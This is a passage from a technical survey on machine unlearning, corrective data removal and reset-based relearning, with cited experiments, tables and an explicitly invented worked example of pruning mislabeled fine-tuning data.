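The earlier three-point example shows why both parts need care. Retraining without (3,0) raises the slope w from 0.357 to 1. The squared error on (3,0) is 9w², so pushing the model away from that point also raises w. With a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies w by 1.18. After six steps w is 0.96, close to the retrained value, but further steps keep raising it, and after 20 steps it is 9.8. Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, call this failure catastrophic unlearning. When they used the push alone on a curve-fitting task, the model gave completely wrong values even at the retained points, and stopping after 100 steps did not prevent this.

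Adding the pull helps only if α is large enough. In the three-point example, any α below 0.78 still sends w to infinity. At α = 0.9, w settles at 1.67, which overshoots the retrained value, and at α = 0.99 it settles at 1.04. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* proves that, in a simplified network, setting α to at least the retained share of the data keeps the training loss low. Here that share is two thirds, which is not enough because (3,0) has a larger input than the other points and so a stronger push. The same paper finds that a smaller α can work with training methods that seek flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

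In this example, the pull alone would give exactly the right answer. But a deep network often fits its retained data almost perfectly before unlearning starts, so those data produce very small gradients, and training on them alone may leave much of the removed data's influence in place.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third operation, resetting some of the weights. Its method, RELOAD, doesn't need the removed data, so a company can delete a user's records immediately. Instead, it takes the gradient of the total loss, saved at the end of training, and subtracts the retained data's gradient to get the removed data's gradient. In the three-point example, the total gradient is 0 and the retained points contribute −6.43, so (3,0) must contribute +6.43.

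RELOAD takes one step up this gradient, gives new random values to the weights it rates as most specific to the removed data, and then trains on the retained data until the loss stops falling. When Newatia and colleagues used it to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-100, the model's accuracy on the removed images was within 0.3 points of a retrained model's, while six other methods differed from it by 13 to 74 points.

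### Damage to similar examples

Similar examples tend to produce similar gradients, so a step that raises the loss on one usually raises it on the others. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, using a network that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups of five classes each. They removed one class, aquarium fish, and tested the network separately on the other four classes of fish and on the 95 unrelated classes. The table shows test accuracy for some of the methods.

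| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Extra training on retained data | 62.3% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
| Push only | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SalUn | 3.0% | 34.9% | 71.8% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

Averaging over all retained classes, as is usual, would hide most of this damage. With DELETE, the average over the 99 retained classes falls by 6 points, from 85.1% to 78.9%, while the other fish classes fall by 77 points.

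Part of the damage comes from the experiment's goal. Cheng and colleagues wanted accuracy on the removed class to be as low as possible, so the model had to stop labeling aquarium fish as "fish" while still using that label for sharks and rays. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognize many of them as fish because it had learned from the other fish. Matching that model would require a smaller change and should do less damage.

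Their own method handles the two conflicting aims in separate stages. The first stage raises the loss on the removed images while holding the loss on unrelated images constant. The second stage repairs the model's performance on the other fish, using only the part of each update that leaves the losses on the removed and unrelated images unchanged to a first approximation. Holding the average loss on the removed images constant was not enough, so they also penalized changes in the distribution of losses. If two removed images each have a loss of 5, for example, those losses can change to 0.1 and 9.9 without changing the average, but the model then gets the first image right.

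Unlearning can also appear to improve accuracy on unrelated data for a trivial reason. In a test on celebrity portraits with four classes, DELETE raised accuracy on the three unaffected classes from 90.8% to 94.0%. Accuracy on the fourth class fell to zero, even though the model should have retained most of that class. The gain probably occurred because a model that never predicts the fourth class can't misclassify other portraits as belonging to it.

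A model can also retain what it learned from removed examples when similar ones stay in the training set. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three image collections and one set of questions and answers in which each target had several altered or paraphrased versions. They removed only the target, then tried to reconstruct the image from the model's weights or asked the model the original question. Much of the target's influence remained after most erasure methods, and even after retraining the image models from scratch. The images that were hardest to erase in the study by Fan and colleagues were redundant in the same way.

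### Mislabeled and tampered data

Privacy requests usually require removing good data, which tends to lower accuracy. Corrective unlearning removes bad data, so it should raise accuracy, at least on the inputs that the bad data affected. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the realistic case where developers have found only some of the bad examples.

They tampered with CIFAR-10 in two ways. In the first, they added a small white pattern to the corner of 500 training images (1% of the total) and gave them all the same label, so the model learned to give that label to any image with the pattern. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (10% of the training images). They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the bad examples and measured accuracy on test images with the pattern in the first case, and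 on cats and dogs in the second.

Retraining without the identified examples worked best when all the corrupted examples had been identified. With the swapped labels, accuracy improved steadily as the identified share grew. With the white pattern, retraining brought no improvement until at least 80% of the tampered images were identified. At 80%, 100 tampered images were still in the training set, and the new model learned the pattern from those.

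Retraining is therefore the wrong standard when some of the bad data remain undetected, because a method that imitates it perfectly will fail in the same way. For privacy requests, the data to remove are known, and the difficulty is mainly the amount of computing. Corrective unlearning also has the statistical problem of inferring from a sample of bad examples what the undetected ones have in common.

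One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the pattern when only 10% of the tampered images were known. It finds and shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. Apparently a few weights link the white pattern to its label, so 50 images are enough to locate them. But shrinking them lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 8.9 points. The method also failed completely on the swapped labels, probably because confusion between cats and dogs involves many weights that the model also needs for other purposes.

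In a later test with 100 tampered images, RELOAD achieved high accuracy on patterned images whenever at least 10% of the tampered images had been identified. RELOAD trains on the retained data, which includes the tampered images that were not identified, so its success must depend on the push and reset before this training.

Pushing a model away from a wrong label works better when there are only two classes, because the other label must be correct. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a text classifier was trained on data in which toxic comments about LGBTQ people were labeled "normal". Unlearning raised the share of such comments in the test set that it recognized as toxic from 22% to 86%. However, its accuracy on harmless comments about the same people fell from 95.5% to 85.9%, because the two kinds of comment are so similar.

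### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning. Untraining aims to match a model trained without S, the examples that a developer hands over for removal. Unlearning aims to match a model trained without S_full, every training example of the same behavior or concept. Retraining without S is therefore the right standard for untraining but the wrong one for unlearning.

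They illustrate the difference with a training set of simple shapes, from which a developer removes two circles and one star. The untrained model still recognizes the removed circles, because many other circles remain, but gets the removed star wrong, because few other stars are left. The unlearned model fails on all circles and stars. If S contains every example of the behavior, the two goals are the same.

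Goel and colleagues' experiments involve unlearning in this sense, because the known bad images represent all the bad images. Retraining without the known images achieves only untraining. Xu and colleagues' results also depend on the distinction between unlearning and untraining. Judged as untraining, a model retrained without a target has forgotten it perfectly, and any trace of the target that remains comes from other examples.

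Unlearning is the less precise goal because S doesn't determine S_full. A handful of mislabeled cats could represent all mislabeled cats, all mislabeled animals or all labels from one careless worker. A method can therefore leave errors in place by generalizing too narrowly, or damage correct knowledge by generalizing too broadly.

### Erasing 200 wrong labels

Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues directly compared removing wrong examples with removing correct ones. They trained a logistic regression on 52 features of web pages to detect phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. To create errors, they picked a random page from a clean training set of 100,000 and reversed the labels of that page and the 199 pages most similar to it.

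Their method draws many candidate sets of weights that fit the full training data well. To erase a subset, it chooses among these candidates with the rule

log P(w | retained data) = log P(w | all data) − log P(removed data | w) + constant,

where w is a set of weights. The chosen weights fit the full data well after subtracting the removed examples' contribution. This step uses no retained data, so extra training on them can't explain a gain.

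In all four corrupted training sets shown, erasing the 200 wrong labels raised accuracy on a test set of 30,127 pages. In a control that erased 30 random subsets of 200 correctly labeled pages, one subset at a time, accuracy fell. So the gain did not come from running the procedure or having fewer examples.

The control has two weaknesses. The wrong labels were all in one small region of the data, while the correct subsets were scattered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. A better control would erase 200 similar pages with correct labels. The fall in accuracy is also suspicious, because retraining without 200 random pages out of 100,000 should hardly change such a simple model. Much of the fall probably comes from choosing among a limited number of candidates instead of finding the best weights. If so, erasing the wrong labels helped enough to more than offset it.

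### Gains from extra training

Most other methods train further on the retained data, and this extra training alone may improve a model that had not finished learning. Goel and colleagues' results show signs of this. The table gives the change in accuracy on test images that the tampering did not affect, averaged over the different shares of the bad data that were identified.

| Data set and tampering | Retraining without the identified data | Extra training on the retained data |
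|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white pattern | +0.75 | +0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, swapped labels | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, white pattern | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, swapped labels | −0.01 | +0.31 |

Both columns use the same retained data, but the models in the right-hand column trained for longer in total and were more accurate in every row. Goel and colleagues also report that these accuracies hardly depended on how much of the bad data they removed, so removal explains little of either gain.

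To isolate the effect of removal, an experimenter can compare the unlearned model with a copy of the original model trained further on the full training set, including the removed examples, for the same number of steps and with the same step sizes. If the unlearned model does better than this control, the gain comes from leaving out the removed data or pushing the model away from it. A common baseline trains the original model further on only the retained data. This baseline also leaves out the removed data, so comparing against it shows only the effect of pushing the model away from that data. Unlearning a random set of the same size shows whether the choice of examples matters.

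Without such a control, some gains are hard to interpret. Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on a language model that had learned facts about fictional authors. Erasing the facts about 1% of these authors raised the model's score on the remaining authors and on general knowledge by 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final training alone may account for this gain, because the main comparison doesn't include a model that received only that training. When they erased 5% or 10% of the authors, the model forgot them but its score did not recover, which they attribute to having at most 195 examples to repair the model with.

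The same problem affects one result from Cheng and colleagues. Without its penalty on changes in the distribution of losses, their method reached 87% accuracy on the other fish, 7 points higher than before unlearning. But the second stage trains the model specifically on those fish.

### Relearning from the same data

The methods described so far try to make a model forget particular examples. Another group deletes part of what the model has learned, then retrains it on all the examples. Forgetting can help a model, although researchers have usually treated it as a fault, especially when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists several cases where it helps, such as when a model has overfitted or when outdated knowledge interferes with new learning.

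Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, call the procedure forget-and-relearn. The forgetting step must lower the model's accuracy on its training data but keep it above chance, so that some of the earlier learning survives. Their version for images resets the later layers to new random values, retrains the whole network and repeats the cycle.

They chose the later layers because a network tends to recognize easy images from its early layers and needs the later ones for hard images. An experiment on handwritten digits supports the general idea that disturbing the weights removes the least useful learning first. They gave 10% of the training images random labels and trained the network until it reproduced all the labels, right and wrong. Resetting some of the weights then lowered accuracy on the mislabeled images more than on the rest. This didn't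 require anyone to identify the wrong labels, but the mislabeled images stay in the training set, so the network can memorize them again.

Zhou and colleagues compared repeated resets with a single long run of the same total number of epochs. The table shows test accuracy for one network and one training loss, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Short run | Long run, no resets | Long run with resets |
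|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 51.0% | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| Birds | 58.9% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft | 57.2% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 56.0% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| Dogs | 63.6% | 66.2% | 68.5% |

The resets gained between 2.0 and 5.5 points, far more than the variation between runs. On flowers, they scored 20 points higher than the short run, but 16 of those points came from longer training. Knowledge evolution, an earlier method that resets a fixed part of every layer, did worse than the long run on all five data sets in this comparison. With a different training loss, it did better on three of them.

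In further experiments on the flower images, Zhou and colleagues traced the improvement to the early layers. When they froze those layers after the first round and kept retraining the later ones, accuracy did not improve noticeably. When they instead gave most of the later layers new random values each round and froze them at those values, the early layers continued to improve. Using the same random values every round helped much less. Repeated resets evidently favor early features that work with many different later layers.

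The benefit seems to depend on having few examples per class, which makes it easy for networks to overfit. Zhou and colleagues also found a significant gain on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but none on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The amount of forgetting matters too, because a network returns to its old solution if it forgets too little and has to start over if it forgets too much. Resetting the early layers instead of the later ones gave lower accuracy than the long training run without resets.

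### Resets in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a program that learns to play a video game, collects its own training data. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. By the end of training, the agent has used its early experiences far more often than its late ones. If it keeps everything and samples evenly, the expected number of times it has used an experience from step t by step T is proportional to ln(T/t). By step 1,000,000, it has used an experience from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

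In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that overfitting to early experience can do lasting damage. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, making 100,000 updates on its first 100 experiences before continuing training normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million further experiences. In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a new network given that agent's stored experiences learned quickly, which showed that the old network had lost the ability to learn from adequate data.

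Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers periodically and keep the buffer. Early updates have not affected the new weights, and from then on every stored experience is equally likely to be sampled. The table shows the average score over the middle half of results for three agents, on 26 Atari games or on simulated movement tasks.

| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
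|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, movement from body measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, movement from camera images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets helped most when the agents made many updates per step, which increases the overfitting. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score. They didn't help much on tasks that the agent already learned reliably, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

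Periodically emptying the replay buffer made performance much worse. Resetting the agent helps here only because the buffer is kept, which lets the agent recover quickly by relearning from everything it has stored.

The agent's performance collapses briefly after each reset, which could be unacceptable for a robot in use. Someone also has to choose how often to reset and how many layers to reset, and the best choice varied between agents. SPR did best when only its last layer was reset, probably because the earlier layers contained visual knowledge that takes longer to relearn.

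*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proposes a general measure of forgetting, based on how much information about a model's earlier state an update destroys. In the deep-learning settings it examines, an intermediate amount of forgetting could make learning most efficient. The paper also proves that an ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability, never forgets. Such a learner would reach the same beliefs whatever order the data came in, so it would have no bias toward early data that a reset could correct.

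## How to use removal deliberately

Teams that remove data to improve a model usually retrain it, because the effect of retraining is easier to interpret than that of unlearning. They first name the target and the budget, form a hypothesis about why some data do harm, and choose a score that fits the hypothesis. They then remove several different amounts of data, retrain with paired seeds, compare the result with controls, confirm it on new test data, and check the results for small groups.

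### The target and the budget

Removing the same data can help one task and hurt another, so the team has to choose its target tasks first. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested a filter that keeps the web pages most similar to the questions in chosen benchmarks. A model trained on pages filtered for HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%. Filtering for MMLU gave 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU. Filtering for ten benchmarks at once gave 59.9% on HellaSwag and 48.9% on MMLU, close to the best score on each.

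A filter that helps a short training run can hurt a very long one, so the choice of filter depends on the compute budget. That budget should cover test runs and scoring the data as well as the final training.

The tests must also be able to detect a difference. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of the scores of a model's last few saved copies, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise predicted well whether small models would rank data sets as larger ones did (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone did. Averaging the scores of the last few copies reduces the noise and requires no extra training.

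### A hypothesis and a score

A score detects only the kind of harm it measures. A specific hypothesis about the harm therefore narrows the choice of score and shows what failure would look like.

| Suspected problem | Suitable score | Evidence against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Disagreement with similar examples, influence, Shapley value | People who check the flagged examples find few errors |
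| Shortcut or oversized group | Counts of each group and label | Worst-group accuracy does not rise |
| Near-duplicates | MinHash signatures | Random removal works as well |
| Poor text | Quality classifier | The gain appears only on tests that resemble the trusted text |
| Easy examples | Early loss, forgetting events | The full-data model catches up with longer training |

Reading 200 flagged examples and 200 random ones takes a few hours and can rule out a bad score before any retraining.

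Scoring can take much less computing than it used to. A team that has to train a model on the full data anyway can collect Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley values during that run. For influence scores, the main burden is storing a gradient for every training example and loading it again for each new set of test examples. An earlier method took 211 seconds to score 233,000 training passages against 1,000 test passages, and 96% of that time went to loading. *LoRIF* compresses the gradients and does the same scoring in 7 seconds. It has also worked on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Computing the gradients still takes roughly as long as one epoch of training.

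A team can often use a smaller model to score the training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, influence scores from image networks 1,000 times smaller than the target model predicted its behavior with a correlation of 0.19, almost as well as the target's own scores, which had a correlation of 0.21. Both correlations are low, so a team should check its scores against some real retraining. Vary and colleagues reduce the work of this check by correcting a bias that comes from using few subsets, which makes 32 random subsets as informative as 96 without the correction.

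### How much to remove

Testing four or five removal amounts, from a few percent of the training data to a third or more, shows whether the gain follows a plausible curve. If harmful examples have the highest scores, accuracy should rise as they are removed and fall once removal reaches useful ones. A gain at 10% but not at 5% or 15% is probably due to chance.

The best amount of data to remove may also depend on the training budget, but the evidence conflicts. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* concludes that larger models need looser filters. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their experiments after allowing for noise, and suspect that the other result depends on extrapolation.

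With a fixed number of training steps, removing more data means repeating the rest more often. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that text can be used about four times before returns diminish significantly. In its own experiments, heavy repetition did similar damage to every data set tested, so using cleaner text does not avoid the problem. As a rough guide, a team that trains on 80 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion should be cautious about keeping fewer than 20 billion.

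### Retraining and controls

The runs with and without the removed data should use the same seeds, and the number of paired runs depends on the smallest gain worth having. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, should not automatically be the same for both. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web collection with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original did better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

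One training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

−η × alignment + ½η² × curvature,

where alignment measures how well the training gradient matches the test gradient, and curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose data set A has alignment 1.0 and curvature 40, and B has 0.9 and 10. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss more (0.00098 against 0.00090). At η = 0.01, B does (0.0085 against 0.0080).

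The safest solution is to tune the learning rate separately for each data set. If that takes too much computing, Wang and colleagues recommend using a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual for the small test runs. When they ranked 23 data sets this way with a model of 125 million weights, the ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with that of separately tuned models of 1 billion weights. At the usual rates, small models' rankings had correlations below 0.75 with those of a tuned larger model. The tests covered only training that goes through the data once. A tiny learning rate is probably a poor way to study wrong labels, because much of their harm comes from the model memorizing them during long training.

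The controls are the full set, the full set with the same number of examples removed at random, and the full set with the suspect examples down-weighted. Together they help explain a gain.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Removal beats the full set and random removal | The removed data did harm | Confirm on new test data |
| Removal beats random removal but not the full set | The removed data were less useful than average | Remove them only to save computing |
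| Random removal also beats the full set | The full-data run was badly tuned | Adjust the penalty, learning rate and training length |
| Down-weighting does as well as removal | Less influence is enough | Choose whichever is simpler to maintain |

### New test data

Each time you compare scores and removal amounts on the validation set, your choice fits that set a little more closely. This kind of fitting can make a model worse on other tests, as happened with the filter aimed at ten benchmarks. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 66.5% on those benchmarks with this filter and 64.8% with a standard one. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2% with the targeted filter and 46.3% with the standard one. A gain that shrinks sharply or reverses on new tests suggests that the choice was fitted too closely to the validation set.

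A team that updates a model regularly can switch to a new model only when it is significantly better than the current one. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) checks this with a one-sided test on the cases that only one of the two models gets right. If there are 100 such cases and the new model is right on 60, the p-value is 0.028. With a threshold of α at each of n updates, the chance that no update makes the model worse is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. For ten updates, this lower bound is 60% at α = 0.05 and 95% at α = 0.005. A strict threshold with a small test set can prevent the team from ever switching.

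This test compares two finished models, so a model can pass because of a lucky random seed rather than because of the removal. The test is suitable for choosing which model to deploy, but deciding whether the removed data did harm requires training with several seeds.

### Small groups

Before training a model, a team can count how many examples each class or group would lose. This can reveal early that a score may be flagging rare examples as errors. Testing whether removal harms a group is harder, because accuracy measured on few test cases is imprecise. With 100 test cases and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a team should collect extra test cases for any group where harm would be unacceptable.

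Tests on small models can also fail to show the damage from removal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on a large language model, warns that smaller models can't memorize rare patterns, which makes repeated data look better than it is. A small model that never learned a rare fact loses nothing when the only pages about it are removed. The developer therefore runs its data experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

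### Predicting a large run from small ones

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small training runs lead to the right choice of data. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on 25 text collections, many of them differently filtered versions of one another. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at the largest size. Comparing models with 150 million weights gave the right answer about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the computing needed at the largest size. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better with the same amount of computing.

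A decision about removal may be less reliable than that, because a full training set and a lightly pruned version are very similar. For models with 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some collections.

A small model may answer hard questions no better than chance, yet still give the correct answers a higher probability after training on better data. On two programming benchmarks, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct choices of training data from near chance to about 80%.

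In some comparisons, the ranking of datasets does not change with model size. *FLUX* (2026) compares three web collections at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights and ranks them in the same order each time. But every model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, far too few to use up the collections. The experiments of Mohri and colleagues suggest that a looser filter does better only after much longer training, so this comparison could not have shown a looser filter overtaking a stricter one.

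A removal that works at small scale can fail at large scale, mainly because poor text harms a larger model less, so removing it helps less, and because the removal increases repetition, which tends to harm a larger model more. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of specialized text with general web pages and varied the number of passes over the specialized text. On scientific and mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 for a model with 50 million weights, but a higher loss for one with 80 million. With 520 million weights, the loss was 0.52 higher after 16 passes, which is a very large difference. A second experiment with six new seeds gave a difference of 0.51. More passes also meant longer training in this design, but the extra training did not make up for the repetition.

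Small test runs often hide this problem because they stop before the data repeat. Suppose a filter keeps 100 billion of 1 trillion tokens and the final run will train on 800 billion. That run will pass over the filtered set eight times, while a test run of 8 billion tokens will use less than a tenth of it once. To match the final run, the team should shrink the data by the same factor of 100 as the training, drawing 1 billion filtered tokens and repeating them eight times. It should also shrink the full pool by that factor, to 10 billion tokens.

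Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, used this method to choose how much web text to mix with a small set of Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, a test with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best share of web text by 0.10, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test, which kept the Wikipedia set at full size. For a model with 30 million weights, the method did worse than the ordinary test. A small random sample loses most duplicates, so a team testing deduplication should sample whole groups of copies.

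### Finding a crossing point

To find out whether a gain will disappear, a team can measure it at two or three model sizes, using the same number of passes over the data as in the final run. Two sizes show whether the gain shrinks as the model grows, and a third gives some indication of whether it shrinks steadily enough to extrapolate. The simplest way to forecast the crossing point is to plot the gain in test loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a straight line, and find where the line reaches zero.

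Wang and Kanamori use similar lines to choose the number of passes over the data, but keep the best three candidates instead of one. On medical papers and court decisions, these three always included the best of the seven options at both 200 and 520 million weights. Testing only the three at 520 million weights would have taken 66% less computing than testing all seven, even counting the smaller runs. For removal, the three candidates could be the full dataset and two versions with different amounts removed.

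### A worked example

This example uses an invented company and invented but realistic numbers. The company uses a language model with 400 million weights to sort customers' messages into 40 categories. It fine-tuned the model on 400,000 messages that its support staff labeled, and each fine-tuning run takes 2 GPU-hours. The team wants accuracy on messages that specialists labeled carefully to rise by at least 0.5 points, with no category losing more than 2 points. It can use up to 150 GPU-hours.

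In a random sample of 200 training messages, 16 labels (8%) are wrong, mostly because staff picked the first category in the menu. The team trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, and scores every message by its loss under the model that did not train on it. In separate runs, it then removes the highest-scoring 3%, 6%, 12% and 24% of messages and retrains with three seeds. On a first test set, accuracy changes by +0.5, +0.9, +0.7 and −0.6 points, respectively. The team chooses to remove 6%, or 24,000 messages. In a sample of these, 64% have wrong labels, so removing them should lower the share of wrong labels from 8% to about 4.4%.

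The differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so eight pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point gain. The team uses eight new seeds and a second test set of 10,000 messages.

| Training data | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 86.10% | – |
| 24,000 flagged messages removed | 86.85% | +0.75 |
| 24,000 random messages removed | 86.02% | −0.08 |
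| 24,000 flagged messages at a fifth of the weight | 86.78% | +0.68 |

The standard error of the gain is 0.18 points from the seeds and 0.15 from the limited test set, or 0.23 combined. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 1.2 points. The gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be smaller than the team wanted.

One category, warranty transfers, fails the check. The score flagged 310 of its 900 training messages, and accuracy on the category fell from 71% to 62% after removal. After two hours of reading, the team finds that most of the 310 labels are correct, so it restores those messages and retrains. On 300 newly labeled warranty messages, the new model scores 72% and the full-data model 71%, while the overall gain hardly changes.

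The company also plans to move to a model with 3.2 billion weights, so the team repeats the comparison at two smaller sizes. Removal lowers the test loss by 0.060 at 100 million weights, 0.048 at 200 million and 0.036 at 400 million. The gain shrinks by 0.012 with each doubling, and at that rate it would reach zero at 3.2 billion. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.004, the 95% interval for the forecast is −0.023 to +0.023, so removal could help or hurt the larger model.

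| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Scoring | 8.0 |
| Trying four amounts | 27.3 |
| Confirmation and controls | 62.1 |
| Retraining after restoring messages | 15.0 |
| Two smaller model sizes | 23.3 |
| Total | 135.7 |

Removal saves 0.12 GPU-hours per training run. At that rate, it would take 67 runs to save as much compute as the scoring used, and more than 1,100 to save as much as the whole study used, so only the gain in accuracy justifies the work. The team removes the flagged messages for the current model, stores them, and plans a new comparison for the larger model.

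### Alternatives to deletion

Deletion is the simplest change to a data set, but the other options keep more of the information in it.

| Option | When it is preferable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | People or a stronger model can find the right answer | Bad corrections add new errors |
| Lower the weight | Examples are noisy but informative | The effect may vanish in long training |
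| Rewrite the text | Useful content sits among menus, adverts or poor writing | The rewriting model can lose or invent facts |
| Change the order | Examples help at one stage of training | The order is hard to test in small runs |

In the example, correcting all 24,000 flagged labels at 20 seconds each would take about 133 hours. Correcting them might improve the model more than removing them, especially in rare categories.

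Rewriting web text has become common. *DataOrchestra* (2026) trains a small language model to decide how to treat each document and to write instructions for a second model that does the rewriting. A deciding model with 1.7 billion weights led to better training text than one with 0.6 billion, but one with 4 billion did slightly worse than both. The paper suggests that the largest model was too conservative and specified only trivial edits.

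Ordering the data by difficulty, known as curriculum learning, keeps every example but changes when the model trains on each one. The evidence for ordering is mixed. General web pages helped GPT-2 with mathematics only at first, but the German models did better when they trained on the best pages throughout. Choosing prompts during reinforcement learning has more support, because the choice can be adjusted as the model progresses.

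### Keeping the removed data

Unless the law or a contract requires deletion, a team can store the removed examples and record each one's score, the model that produced the score, and the reason for removal. A later team can then restore examples for a larger model or a longer training run. It should not rely on the old scores alone, because an example that was too hard or too noisy for one model may be useful to another.

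If removing data leaves a gap in what a model learned, the team would have to train it further on that data or start again, because restoring the file does not change the trained model. Either option may be too expensive for a large model, so before training one, it is worth repeating the comparison at the largest size the team can afford.
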